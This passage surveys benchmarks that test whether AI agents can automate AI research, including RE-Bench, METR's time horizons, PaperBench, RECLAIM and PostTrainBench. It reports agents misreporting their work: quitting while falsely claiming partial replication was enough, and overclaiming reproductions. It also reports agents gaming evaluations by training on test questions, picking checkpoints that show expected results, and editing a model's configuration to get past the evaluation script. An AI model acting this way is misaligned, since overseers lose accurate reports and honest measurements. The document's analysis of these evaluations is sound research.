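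RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low even on this part is unlikely to speed up AI research much. A high score doesn't show that a model would speed up research, since it could still fail at everything outside the seven environments. Once scores are high, the benchmark can no longer do much to rule out danger, and the company needs other evidence.

Laboratories also use other evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the tests of AI research ability that Anthropic reported for Claude 4 Opus, including a hard subset of a software-engineering benchmark, a data-deduplication task from METR and Anthropic's internal research suites. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), published in May, gives no new RE-Bench score and relies on the safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October, Google DeepMind's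 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the risks from automated AI research more broadly. It found no significant acceleration of the whole research process, although AI was automating some components with people still involved.

### From RE-Bench to time horizons

METR also uses RE-Bench's results to calculate its time horizon, probably the best-known measure of progress in AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long a task takes a person when the model completes tasks of that length with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a time horizon of 12 hours fails about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, but it may finish one of them in an hour.

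The paper combined RE-Bench with HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, and SWAA, a set of very short ones, totaling 170 tasks. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of completing a task from how long the task takes humans. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. As a simplified example, if the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, a model with an eight-hour horizon would complete 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour tasks.

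RE-Bench's few environments strongly influence the horizon because they are among the longest tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for models at the time. One or two extra successes in that range could raise the horizon noticeably, and success on RE-Bench tasks of eight hours or more could raise it further. The post argues that a company could raise the horizon this way by training on machine-learning problems similar to those in the suite.

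*Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, a LessWrong post, asked how o3 could have the longest time horizon in METR's early evaluation while doing rather poorly on RE-Bench. The post warned against reading much into the poor result because the sample was so small. METR also measures time horizon on many tasks unrelated to training models, so a long horizon is weak evidence of ability at RL work.

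Saturation is a more basic problem, because the curve needs some failures to show where success falls to 50%. If a model passes almost every long task, that point lies beyond METR's tasks, and small choices in the analysis can change the estimate a lot. The original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set in January, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new set nearly saturated.

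In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported that fixing a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 but treats the figure as approximate, partly because the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

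### What a win shows about RL work

A high score on RE-Bench is good evidence that an agent can improve working training code. This skill is useful for RL because faster code allows more experiments. An agent that cuts a fine-tuning script's runtime from 300 seconds to 47 could probably find inefficiencies in an RL trainer too.

Speeding up an RL run is riskier, though, because a change that saves time can also change the experiment. For example, an agent could send new weights to the inference engine less often, but doing this in only one of the two partial-credit runs would spoil the comparison. Someone has to decide which parts of the program must stay the same, and RE-Bench specifies most of this in advance.

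RE-Bench also provides clean starting code. An agent asked to run an RL experiment may start with only a base model, a set of problems and two libraries whose versions conflict. Getting from there to a first working run is a separate task, and it can fail in ways that the benchmark's starting solutions avoid.

The known score makes a larger difference, because in most of the environments the agent can try a change, check the score and keep the change if the score went up. Best-of-k scoring rewards this, but the approach works poorly when measurements are noisy. Suppose an agent trains 16 equally good models, and test noise has a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest-scoring model will, on average, look about 3.5 points better than it is. To avoid reporting this as an improvement, the agent needs to test that model again on fresh questions.

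Scaling Law Experiment may be the most informative environment for someone planning RL work, because the agent has to commit to an answer without a score to guide it, as a researcher does when a full-size run is too expensive to repeat. Gemini 3 Pro's doubled score there is encouraging, but the result covers only one environment and the gain is relative to an older model.

Finally, each RE-Bench attempt runs on a single machine. This is enough for GRPO on a small model and arithmetic problems, but not for large multi-turn runs or models that must be spread over several machines. Google's two-hour attempts would also be too short for a three-hour RL run, so an agent could do very well under that limit without ever having to decide whether to continue a long run that looks bad at the halfway point.

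## Rebuilding a published experiment: PaperBench

In PaperBench, the agent receives a research paper and has to rebuild its experiments from an empty folder. It has neither the working code that RE-Bench provides nor the score to improve that most RE-Bench environments include. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI chose 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected for special presentation. They estimate that replicating each one would take a human expert at least several days.

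The agent also gets an addendum with clarifications from the paper's authors. It may browse the web and download datasets, but not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. A monitor searches the agent's logs for forbidden web addresses, which led Starace and colleagues to disqualify 10 of their 646 runs.

The agent submits its code with a script called reproduce.sh that runs every experiment. The benchmark copies the code to a fresh machine with one A10 GPU and runs the script there, so the script has to produce the results again without the agent's help. Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours for this step, but the agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most of them trained very little.

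The 20 papers are easier to replicate than most. Starace and colleagues left out papers that give too little detail or that need several machines, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants.

### The rubric

Most replications get some things right and others wrong, so each paper has a rubric, which Starace and colleagues wrote with one of its authors. The rubric is a tree. The root stands for the whole replication, the branches for its main parts, and each leaf for one requirement that a grader can mark as passed or failed. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves of three types:

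- A code leaf passes if the source code correctly implements something, such as one part of a neural network. There are 3,674 of these.
- An execution leaf passes if running the script actually carried out a given experiment. There are 4,076.
- A result leaf passes if the output agrees with a finding in the paper. There are only 566.

Each leaf and branch has a weight, and the score of a branch is the weighted average of whatever sits directly below it. Suppose the partial-credit experiment from the first section were a published paper, and its finding was that partial credit raises accuracy by five points. A very small rubric might look like this:

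| Branch (weight) | Requirement | Type | Weight | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | GRPO trainer is correct | code | 1 | yes |
| Method (2) | Both reward functions are correct | code | 1 | yes |
| Comparison (3) | Test code is correct | code | 1 | yes |
| Comparison (3) | Both training runs finished | execution | 1 | yes |
| Comparison (3) | Partial credit wins by about five points | result | 2 | no |

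The method branch scores 1. The comparison branch scores (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5. The whole replication scores (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.7, or 70%, although it failed to reproduce the paper's only finding. If the agent had written the same code but never started the training runs, it would have scored 55%.

PaperBench has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, which skips the run on a fresh machine and grades only the code leaves. The submission in the example would score 100% on Code-Dev with or without the training runs.

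Starace and colleagues give partial credit because a rubric made only of result leaves would put almost every agent at zero. But two agents with the same percentage may have done very different things. The benchmark's headline figure is the average of the 20 paper scores, and *ReproAgent* (2026) describes the same averaging for Code-Dev. A physics-based neural network paper with 1,963 leaves therefore counts the same as an image generation paper with 69.

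### The automatic judge

Grading one replication by hand takes tens of hours, so a language model acts as the judge. For each leaf, the judge reads the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files in the submission. On result leaves it reads the script, its log and its output files, but not the source code. A program that only prints the paper's numbers might therefore pass a result leaf, although it should fail the execution leaf beside it.

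To test the judge, Starace and colleagues had people grade partial replications of five papers leaf by leaf. OpenAI's o3-mini gave the same mark as the human graders on 83% of the leaves and cost $66 per paper. The larger o1 model was one percentage point more accurate but cost more than ten times as much.

As a judge, o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.94 on result leaves, 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.72 on code leaves. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong passes and missed ones. The pattern makes sense, since comparing two numbers is easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code is correct without running it. Code-Dev scores depend entirely on code leaves, which the judge grades least accurately.

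Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but a consistent bias in the judge shifts the total. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 10% of good leaves and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones, and all leaves have equal weight. A submission that deserves 30% would get 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. One that deserves 90% would get 83%, so a lenient judge inflates the scores of weak submissions most. Starace and colleagues did not test their judge on submissions designed to fool it, and they say they cannot rule out loopholes.

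### What agents could do in 2025

In the first experiments, each agent had 12 hours and one A10 GPU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 21.0% and o1 second with 13.2%. The other four models scored 6% or less. Every model except Claude often stopped early, reporting either that it had finished or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. Many justified stopping by wrongly claiming that the instructions required only a partial replication.

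Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop and told the models to take one small step at a time. They call this scaffold IterativeAgent. It raised o1's score to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%, but it lowered Claude's to 16.1%. Extending o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 added less than two points.

Eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers. Three people tried each paper, and after a week only the best attempt continued. On the three papers with full data, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 got 26.6%. As on RE-Bench, the agent led early and then fell behind. o1 earned most of its score in the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because their figure uses the best of three attempts and o1's is an average.

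The scores by leaf type explain more than the totals:

| Average score (%) | Code | Execution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, free to stop | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1, free to stop | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, made to continue | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, made to continue for 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

When o1 was made to continue, all of its gain came from writing more than twice as much of the code the rubrics required, but it got no more of that code to run. The agents' zeros are less surprising given that even strong PhD students (last row) matched less than 10% of the results by weight.

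### What a score of 93% means

Alibaba released the model Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters* reported that it scored 93 on PaperBench, the highest in Alibaba's comparison. Compared with the 21.0% from 2025, this score makes it look as if agents have almost solved replication.

The two figures come from different tests. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, says in a note on its model card that the 93.0% is a Code-Dev score. The agent used the simple scaffold from 2025 with a 12-hour limit per run. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and the score is the average of three runs. The same table gives 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

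The proper comparison from 2025 is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev. A rise from 43% to 93% is still a large improvement and good evidence that agents can now turn a paper's description of a method into plausible code. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the judge also changed, and the card gives no accuracy figure for the new judge. Gaps of two or three points between the leading models probably mean little.

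Scores on the full benchmark are much lower. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on all 20 papers, with 24 hours and one H20 GPU per paper and GPT-5.4 as the judge. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 29.5%, and their own system, AiScientist, scored 33.7% with GLM-5. Grading alone cost about $832 for the 20 papers, which may be one reason a company would publish the Code-Dev score instead.

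GPT-5.5's successors would presumably do better on the full test. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.5% on Code-Dev, is only the next version, so most of the gap between 30% and 90% probably comes from the leaves that need an experiment to run and its results to match.

In AiScientist, one agent coordinates several specialists, which write their plans, experiment logs and diagnoses to shared files, so that a specialist called back hours later can see what has already failed. Removing these files lowered the score by 6.4 points. Making the model keep working, which had helped o1 so much, did not help GLM-5. It scored 22.6% when free to stop and 22.4% with IterativeAgent, while the cost per paper rose from $4.90 to $54.90.

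### The four papers on reinforcement learning

Four of the 20 papers are about RL. They train agents mainly in games and simulated control tasks, so none of them tests RL on language models, but they involve the same long runs and unstable rewards.

| Score (%) | o1, made to continue (2025) | Codex with GPT-5.5 (2026) | AiScientist with GLM-5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional reward encodings | 31.3 | 14.1 | 29.0 |
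| Forgetting during RL fine-tuning | 9.8 | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| RICE (escaping training bottlenecks) | 14.3 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| SAPG (policy gradients split across groups) | 17.7 | 18.2 | 31.7 |
| Average of the four | 18.3 | 10.4 | 19.8 |
| Average of the other 16 papers | 26.0 | 34.2 | 37.2 |

The first column has a different judge and different hardware from the other two, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is worse at RL than o1. Within each column, scores on the RL papers are well below scores on the rest, and GPT-5.5's are less than a third as high. Four papers are a small sample, but they are the only direct evidence in PaperBench about RL, and they don't support assuming that an agent with a high average score will also do well on RL.

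The paper closest to language-model post-training studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-5.5 scored 45.7% on replicating this paper. DPO needs no rollouts during training, so its code is closer to SFT than to GRPO, which may be why the paper was easier.

### One result, right or wrong

Partial credit makes it hard to tell how often an agent completes a replication. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *RECLAIM*, using 100 papers from a 2025 conference. For each paper, they chose one target result in advance, such as 79.42% accuracy on a satellite-image test. The agent has to reach that result, within a tolerance, in an experiment it runs itself. A judge traces the agent's reported number to the run that produced it, and a number copied from the paper scores zero.

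In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, the best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers with released code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 27% when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and 15% when there was no code, as in PaperBench. The tests covered four cheaper models and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the best agents available would probably do better.

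Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their GPU budget, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain the failures. On the papers that were most expensive to replicate, the agents used only 6.2% of it, and one attempt in 48 succeeded. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a published figure before they spent GPU time on it.

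The agents also reported their own success inaccurately. They claimed 128 reproductions, while the judge confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the judge confirmed 10, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 and the judge confirmed 27. These discrepancies are a reason to read an agent's logs as well as its final report.

In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got results outside the tolerance. No one repeated these experiments by hand, so the cause could be a subtle error, different hardware or an unlucky random seed. *RECLAIM*'s judge had an F1 of 0.82 against human graders, about the same as PaperBench's judge. *PaperBenchX* (2026) extends replication to other sciences and likewise requires evidence that someone else can replay.

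### Replica: training agents to replicate

Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write, far too slow for producing training data. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) at the AI laboratory Inherent automated most of the work. Their collection, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. For each task, a model blanks out one results figure in a paper. The agent then has 60 minutes and a seventh of an H200 GPU to recreate the figure. Many of the original experiments could not run within these limits, so the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the claim.

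Claude Opus 4.7 writes the rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, which keeps it focused on the claim instead of on axis ranges and exact values. GPT-5.5 then grades the attempt. It can read the code and the full record of the agent's work, compare the new figure with the original, and rerun parts of the experiment. The grade covers how well the figure matches, whether it supports the claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it cheated.

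Falck and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with GRPO, using these grades as the reward. The model made eight attempts at each task and could call Codex to write code. A single grade was too noisy, so they averaged three for every attempt. The judge also estimated how much each step had contributed, and training gave more weight to the steps it rated as contributing more. They call the resulting agent Faraday.

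Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks. Its results on 68 new tasks from scientific papers are a better measure, and there it beat both on 60%. Its average score on the new tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's with GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues also ran 24 rounds of automatic improvements to Codex's prompt, but these hardly narrowed the gap.

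The main doubt is that Faraday may partly have learned what this kind of judge rewards, since the same kind supplied both the reward and the final scores. Experts' rankings of attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.19 with the judge's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between two experts was only slightly higher, at 0.30. These tasks were unusually contentious, chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them. For a second study, Falck and colleagues picked 41 attempts that the judge had rated far above the competition, and experts preferred Faraday's work in 29 of them. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that experts would prefer it on average.

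Individual cases are more informative, although Falck and colleagues picked them from Faraday's clearest wins. One paper trained a neural network to produce precisely timed signals, and at first the training failed for both agents. Codex on its own used special starting weights and extra training objectives to push the network towards the desired behaviour, then selected a checkpoint that showed the expected result. Under Faraday, Codex tried to build the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. On a materials-science paper, Faraday did five runs at each training size and reported the spread, while the best attempt by Codex alone did one.

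### What replication adds to a higher score

An agent in a Kaggle competition can use any method that raises the score, but a replication must use the paper's method and reproduce its finding, which is often a comparison. For example, one of PaperBench's result leaves requires evidence that a method does worse on average in every setting without a certain component. The agent can pass it only by running the method with and without that component, and improving either version beyond the paper's doesn't help. A replication of the partial-credit experiment would likewise need both training runs.

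The agent also has to fill in what the paper leaves out. In an RL paper, this could be the length limit on answers or the way the checker extracts the final number, and Verma's flat reward at 256 tokens shows how much such a detail can matter. PaperBench helps by supplying the authors' clarifications. People struggle with missing details too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long-running effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code, so an agent may sometimes fail because of gaps in the paper.

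Replication has one advantage over new research because the right answer is already known. If a paper reports 52% for plain GRPO and the agent's version gets 40%, the agent can detect a problem before it compares any rewards. A new experiment has no published answer, but its baseline often does. Someone who gives an agent the partial-credit experiment can ask it to reproduce a published GRPO result on the same base model first, and to change the reward only once its result matches the published one.

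## Post-training a base language model: PostTrainBench

In PostTrainBench, the agent gets only a base model and a test, and must work out how to raise the model's score. Replication tasks, by contrast, start from a paper that describes the method. Rank and colleagues made 28 tasks by pairing each of four base models with each of seven tests. The models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, where the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

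For each task, the agent has ten hours on one H100, with internet access and common software libraries but no starter code, training data or recommended settings. One script shows the time left, and another runs the test on any model the agent has trained. The agent may not train on the test's questions or answers, alter the evaluation script, or fine-tune any model except the one assigned. If a judge model finds that a run used forbidden data or a forbidden model, the run gets the base model's score.

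Unlike an MLE-bench agent, a PostTrainBench agent can run the real test repeatedly, look at the questions its model got wrong, and submit the checkpoint that scored highest, so the final scores are slightly inflated.

PostTrainBench is fairly cheap to run. Rank and colleagues estimate that GPU time costs at most $30 per task, or $840 for all 28. Running the model that drives the agent adds $600–750 for Claude Opus 4.6 and under $35 for GPT-5.2.

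### How the score works

The seven tests differ a great deal in how much post-training helps. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can write a correct call to a software function, the four base models average 1.5%. The instruction-tuned versions released by the models' developers average 85.0%. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the averages are 1.7% and 29.2%. A plain average over the tests would depend mostly on the ones with large gaps, so PostTrainBench gives each test a weight:

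weight = 1 ÷ (official model's score − base model's score)

PostTrainBench then scales the weights to add up to 1. AIME's gap is 27.5 points and BFCL's is 83.5, so a point gained on AIME counts about three times as much as a point gained on BFCL. The formula gives more weight to tests where official post-training improves scores least, because the benchmark's designers treat a small improvement as a sign that the test is hard.

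With these weights, closing the whole gap between the base and official models on any one test adds 6.2 points to the overall score. The base models score 7.5 overall and the official models 51.1, so an agent that scores 29.3 has closed half the gap on average across the tests.

| Test | Weight | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | Official model |
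|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy (medical advice) | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
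| BFCL (function calls) | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

(Scores are percentages from March 2026, averaged over the four target models.)

A small official gain doesn't always mean a test is hard, though. GPQA is multiple choice, so random guessing would score 25%. The base models score only 8.5% because so many of their answers are in the wrong format. A model that learned the right format and guessed at random would close 60% of GPQA's gap and add 3.7 points to the overall score.

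### One run, step by step

Rank and colleagues publish a condensed log of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, which tests whether a model can complete Python functions from their descriptions.

1. The agent wrote a list of seven tasks, checked the timer and the GPU, and tested the base model on 20 problems. It solved none.

2. It searched the web for a dataset of coding exercises and wrote a script for SFT with LoRA. The script dropped any example containing one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval. This was a sensible precaution but probably an incomplete one, since the test has 164 problems.

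3. It started training on 203,178 examples, the run that timed out after nearly six hours. The progress bar was predicting nine more hours at that point. The plan needed almost 15 hours and could never have fitted into ten, which a speed test of a few minutes would have shown.

4. With just under four hours left, it went through 20,000 of the examples once, and this run finished.

5. The trained model then failed to load. Gemma 3 also accepts images, so the evaluation software expected a configuration file for image processing that the agent hadn't saved. The agent worked out the reason, downloaded the file from the original model and ran the test. The model solved 43 of 150 problems, or 28.7%.

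6. It trained again, this time going through 30,000 examples twice. The new model solved 56 of 150, or 37.3%, and the agent submitted it.

The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model use. Before training, Gemma solves only 0.5% of HumanEval problems even with examples in the prompt, so training made a large difference here. The agent also recovered from two failures.

The run is much weaker as an experiment. The agent changed both the number of examples and the number of passes between the last two models, so nobody can tell which change helped. With 150 problems, chance alone can easily move a score by four points.

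### What the first agents gained

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 23.2, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 21.6 and GPT-5.2 with 21.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9. By the conversion above, Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap to the official models.

Few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt, raised the base models' average score from 7.5 to 18.1 without any training. The examples show the model what an answer should look like. Agents can't use few-shot prompting, since the evaluation script fixes the prompt. The few-shot score is still the more revealing comparison, because it shows how much the base models could already do before post-training.

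On six of the seven tests, Opus 4.6's trained models scored about the same as few-shot prompting or worse. They were seven points worse on HumanEval and four points worse on GSM8K. On BFCL, the few-shot examples barely helped, while training raised the score to 75.9%. That 74-point difference contributes 5.5 points to the overall score, slightly more than the agent's entire 5.1-point lead.

Much of the early gain therefore came from formatting. Rank and colleagues had predicted that agents would fairly easily raise the score from 7.5 to about 30 by teaching models to follow instructions and format answers correctly. Plain SFT does this well, and many examples of how to do it are available online. The researchers thought that getting near 50 would probably require distillation (training on the output of a more capable model), RL or new methods.

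In the partial-credit experiment, few-shot prompting the base model before any RL would take little compute and give an estimate of how much accuracy the model could gain from format alone. Starting both runs from the same checkpoint, after a short round of SFT on correctly formatted answers, would remove most of this effect.

Agents also used their time poorly. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually stopped within two or three hours. Opus 4.5 improved little after the fifth hour, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at the tenth. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because the agents often stopped well before ten hours.

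The scaffold strongly affected some models' scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 7.7, barely above the untrained models, in the open-source scaffold OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code. More reasoning didn't always help. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored lower at high reasoning effort (17.2) than at medium effort. PostTrainBench suggests that the longer reasoning may have filled the agent's context, so the scaffold had to compress it more often.

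### Beating Google at function calling

In PostTrainBench's best-known result, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's own instruction-tuned version scores 67%. In another run, an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official model. The second result is arguably more impressive because the developer, Hugging Face, had trained SmolLM3 specifically to use tools.

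Both wins are real but narrow. Google wanted one model that could chat, reason, write code, handle many languages and refuse dangerous requests, while the agent only needed a high score on one test. Nobody checked whether the agent's model had become worse at other things. PostTrainBench also uses only one part of BFCL, in which the model sees a request and a function description and has to write a call with exactly the right arguments. A few hours of SFT can teach this rigid format well.

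The result was also unreliable. Over three runs on all four target models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on BFCL, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. In some of its other BFCL runs, the agent trained on the test questions, so those runs lost their scores and lowered the average.

Rank and colleagues list a third win, 33% against 31% for Gemma on GPQA, and call it substantial, but it probably isn't. This version of GPQA has 448 questions, so each score has a standard error of about two points, and both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

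Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard, says the overall score reflects broad post-training competence because it covers so many tasks. This fairly describes the agent but not the models it produces, since each model was trained for a single test.

### Scores since March

The conference version of the paper (Rank and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports a higher score for the best agent, 27.9. The benchmark has also changed since its first release. Version 1.1, from July, made cheating harder, and version 1.2, from September, has a judge that checks how agents use outside models through an API (a paid connection to a model on a company's servers). *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists official results for version 1.1. The version 1.2 scores below come from a results table dated 13 November 2026.

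| Version | Agent's model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (March 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Original | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Original | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| 1.1 (July 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 27.2 |
| 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6 |
| 1.1 | Kimi K3 | 32.0 |
| 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.2 (September 2026) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.0 |
| 1.2 | GPT-6 Astra | 41.9 |
| 1.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.8 |

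Scores from different versions are not directly comparable, mainly because of how the benchmark penalizes cheating. A run that breaks the rules is scored as if the agent had done nothing, so a stricter judge can lower an agent's score even if its behavior doesn't change. Suppose an agent closes 60% of the gap on every task and scores 33.7. If a new judge rejects four of its 28 runs, the score drops to about 30.

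The scoring of failed runs also seems to have changed. In March, a few agents scored below the base models because their training had damaged the models they submitted. Under the official procedure that Gao and colleagues describe, such a model gets the base model's score instead. This helps weak agents most, but it also protects a strong agent that has one bad run.

The known changes to the judging make high scores harder to get, so the rise from 33.8 to 43.8 probably reflects better agents. If the reference scores are unchanged, Opus 5.5 has closed about 83% of the gap to the official models, well beyond what the benchmark's designers expected from format alone. The order of the top three is less certain, because Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra is about the same as the standard deviation of Opus 4.6's three runs in March, which was 1.8 points.

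### Learning from a larger model

Distillation accounts for some of the newer gains. The agent downloads a larger open model, has it answer many questions and uses SFT to train the target model on the answers. PostTrainBench doesn't prohibit this if the larger model runs locally.

Among the agents Gao and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger teacher in 10 of its 28 runs and had the best score, 36.4. GLM-5.2 did so in two runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Six of DeepSeek's ten cases were on the medical and creative-writing tests, the only two on which Claude Fable 5 used distillation in its official runs. Both tests use a judge model to grade open-ended answers, so there is no simple correct answer to train towards, but a larger model can supply good examples.

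Gao and colleagues worry that distillation may give agents a relatively simple way to raise their scores. Distillation is still ordinary practice for someone who wants a good small model. It matters more in an experiment on rewards, because a target model that has already learned from a strong teacher may have little left to gain from RL. Both runs in the partial-credit experiment would have to start from the same distilled checkpoint, and the agent would have to report using one.

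### Models that do not stop writing

Learning the right format includes learning when to stop. A language model ends an answer by producing a special end-of-sequence token, and the software running the model stops when this token appears. The chat format used in the tests often marks the end of an answer with a different token, which a base model trained on documents has hardly ever had to produce. If the agent doesn't train the model to produce this token, or doesn't list it in the model's configuration, the model may answer correctly and then keep writing until it reaches the length limit.

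This was the most common fault in 100 sessions that Gao and colleagues recorded while strong agents post-trained models. In 23 of them the trained model failed to stop properly. In 22 the agent had used too little training data, in another count of 22 more than 90% of the data was synthetic (written by a model), and in four the agent submitted no final model. (A session could have more than one fault.)

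The fault often appeared after LoRA training on small datasets. LoRA usually leaves the model's representation of individual tokens frozen, which may be why the model has trouble learning to use an unfamiliar token. Training all the weights with the right configuration prevented many of these failures. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA in nearly all of its tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights about two-thirds of the time.

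In a second set of 100 sessions, the agents received written advice to check special tokens, diagnose wrong answers and submit in the expected form. Cases of too little data fell from 22 to 3, so the agents could easily correct this problem once someone mentioned it. The advice reduced stopping-token failures less, from 23 to 14.

In another run, Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3 with the wrong chat format and noticed only afterwards. It couldn't change the evaluation script, so it edited the model's configuration to identify SmolLM3 as a different type of model, which made the script use the format used in training. The agent mentioned this in its final message. The edit prevented the format mismatch from lowering the score, but someone who used the model with SmolLM3's normal format would have got worse results.

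If a model doesn't stop after answering, a checker that reads the last number may pick one from the rambling that follows instead of the answer. In an RL experiment, this could produce a flat reward, as Verma's 256-token limit did. Reading twenty full answers from the starting model before any RL would reveal the problem in a few minutes.

### The Lite version

In July 2026, OpenAI included a smaller version, PostTrainBench Lite, in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety and capability report published with the model. Lite covers three of the target models (it leaves out Gemma) and four tests: AIME, BFCL, GSM8K and HumanEval. The agent has five hours for each of the 12 resulting tasks, instead of ten. A program can check the answers to all four tests, so in principle they suit RL with verifiable rewards.

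Lite also has its own scale:

reward = (agent's model − base model) ÷ (official model − base model), limited to between 0 and 1

If the base model scores 20% on GSM8K, the official model 87% and the agent's model 56%, the reward is 36 ÷ 67 = 0.54. A model that scores below the base model gets 0, as does a run that the judge classifies as cheating. The reward is capped at 1, even if the agent's model beats the official one. SmolLM3's 91% on function calling would therefore earn the same reward as 84%, so beating the official model on one benchmark can't make up for failures on others.

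OpenAI reports that two of the GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, did better than GPT-5.5 at preparing data and at running experiments within the time limit. It adds that they often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and couldn't yet reliably design and carry out full training recipes for different models and goals. At higher reasoning effort, they sometimes focused too narrowly on the evaluation, which also hurt their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same 12 tasks and the same formula but doesn't discuss the agent's strategies.

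Scores on Lite look much higher than on the full benchmark because they use a different scale. Gao and colleagues ran several agents on both. Converting the full scores into the share of the gap closed makes them comparable:

| Agent's model | Full score | Share of gap closed on the full benchmark | Lite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.1 | 13% | 6% |
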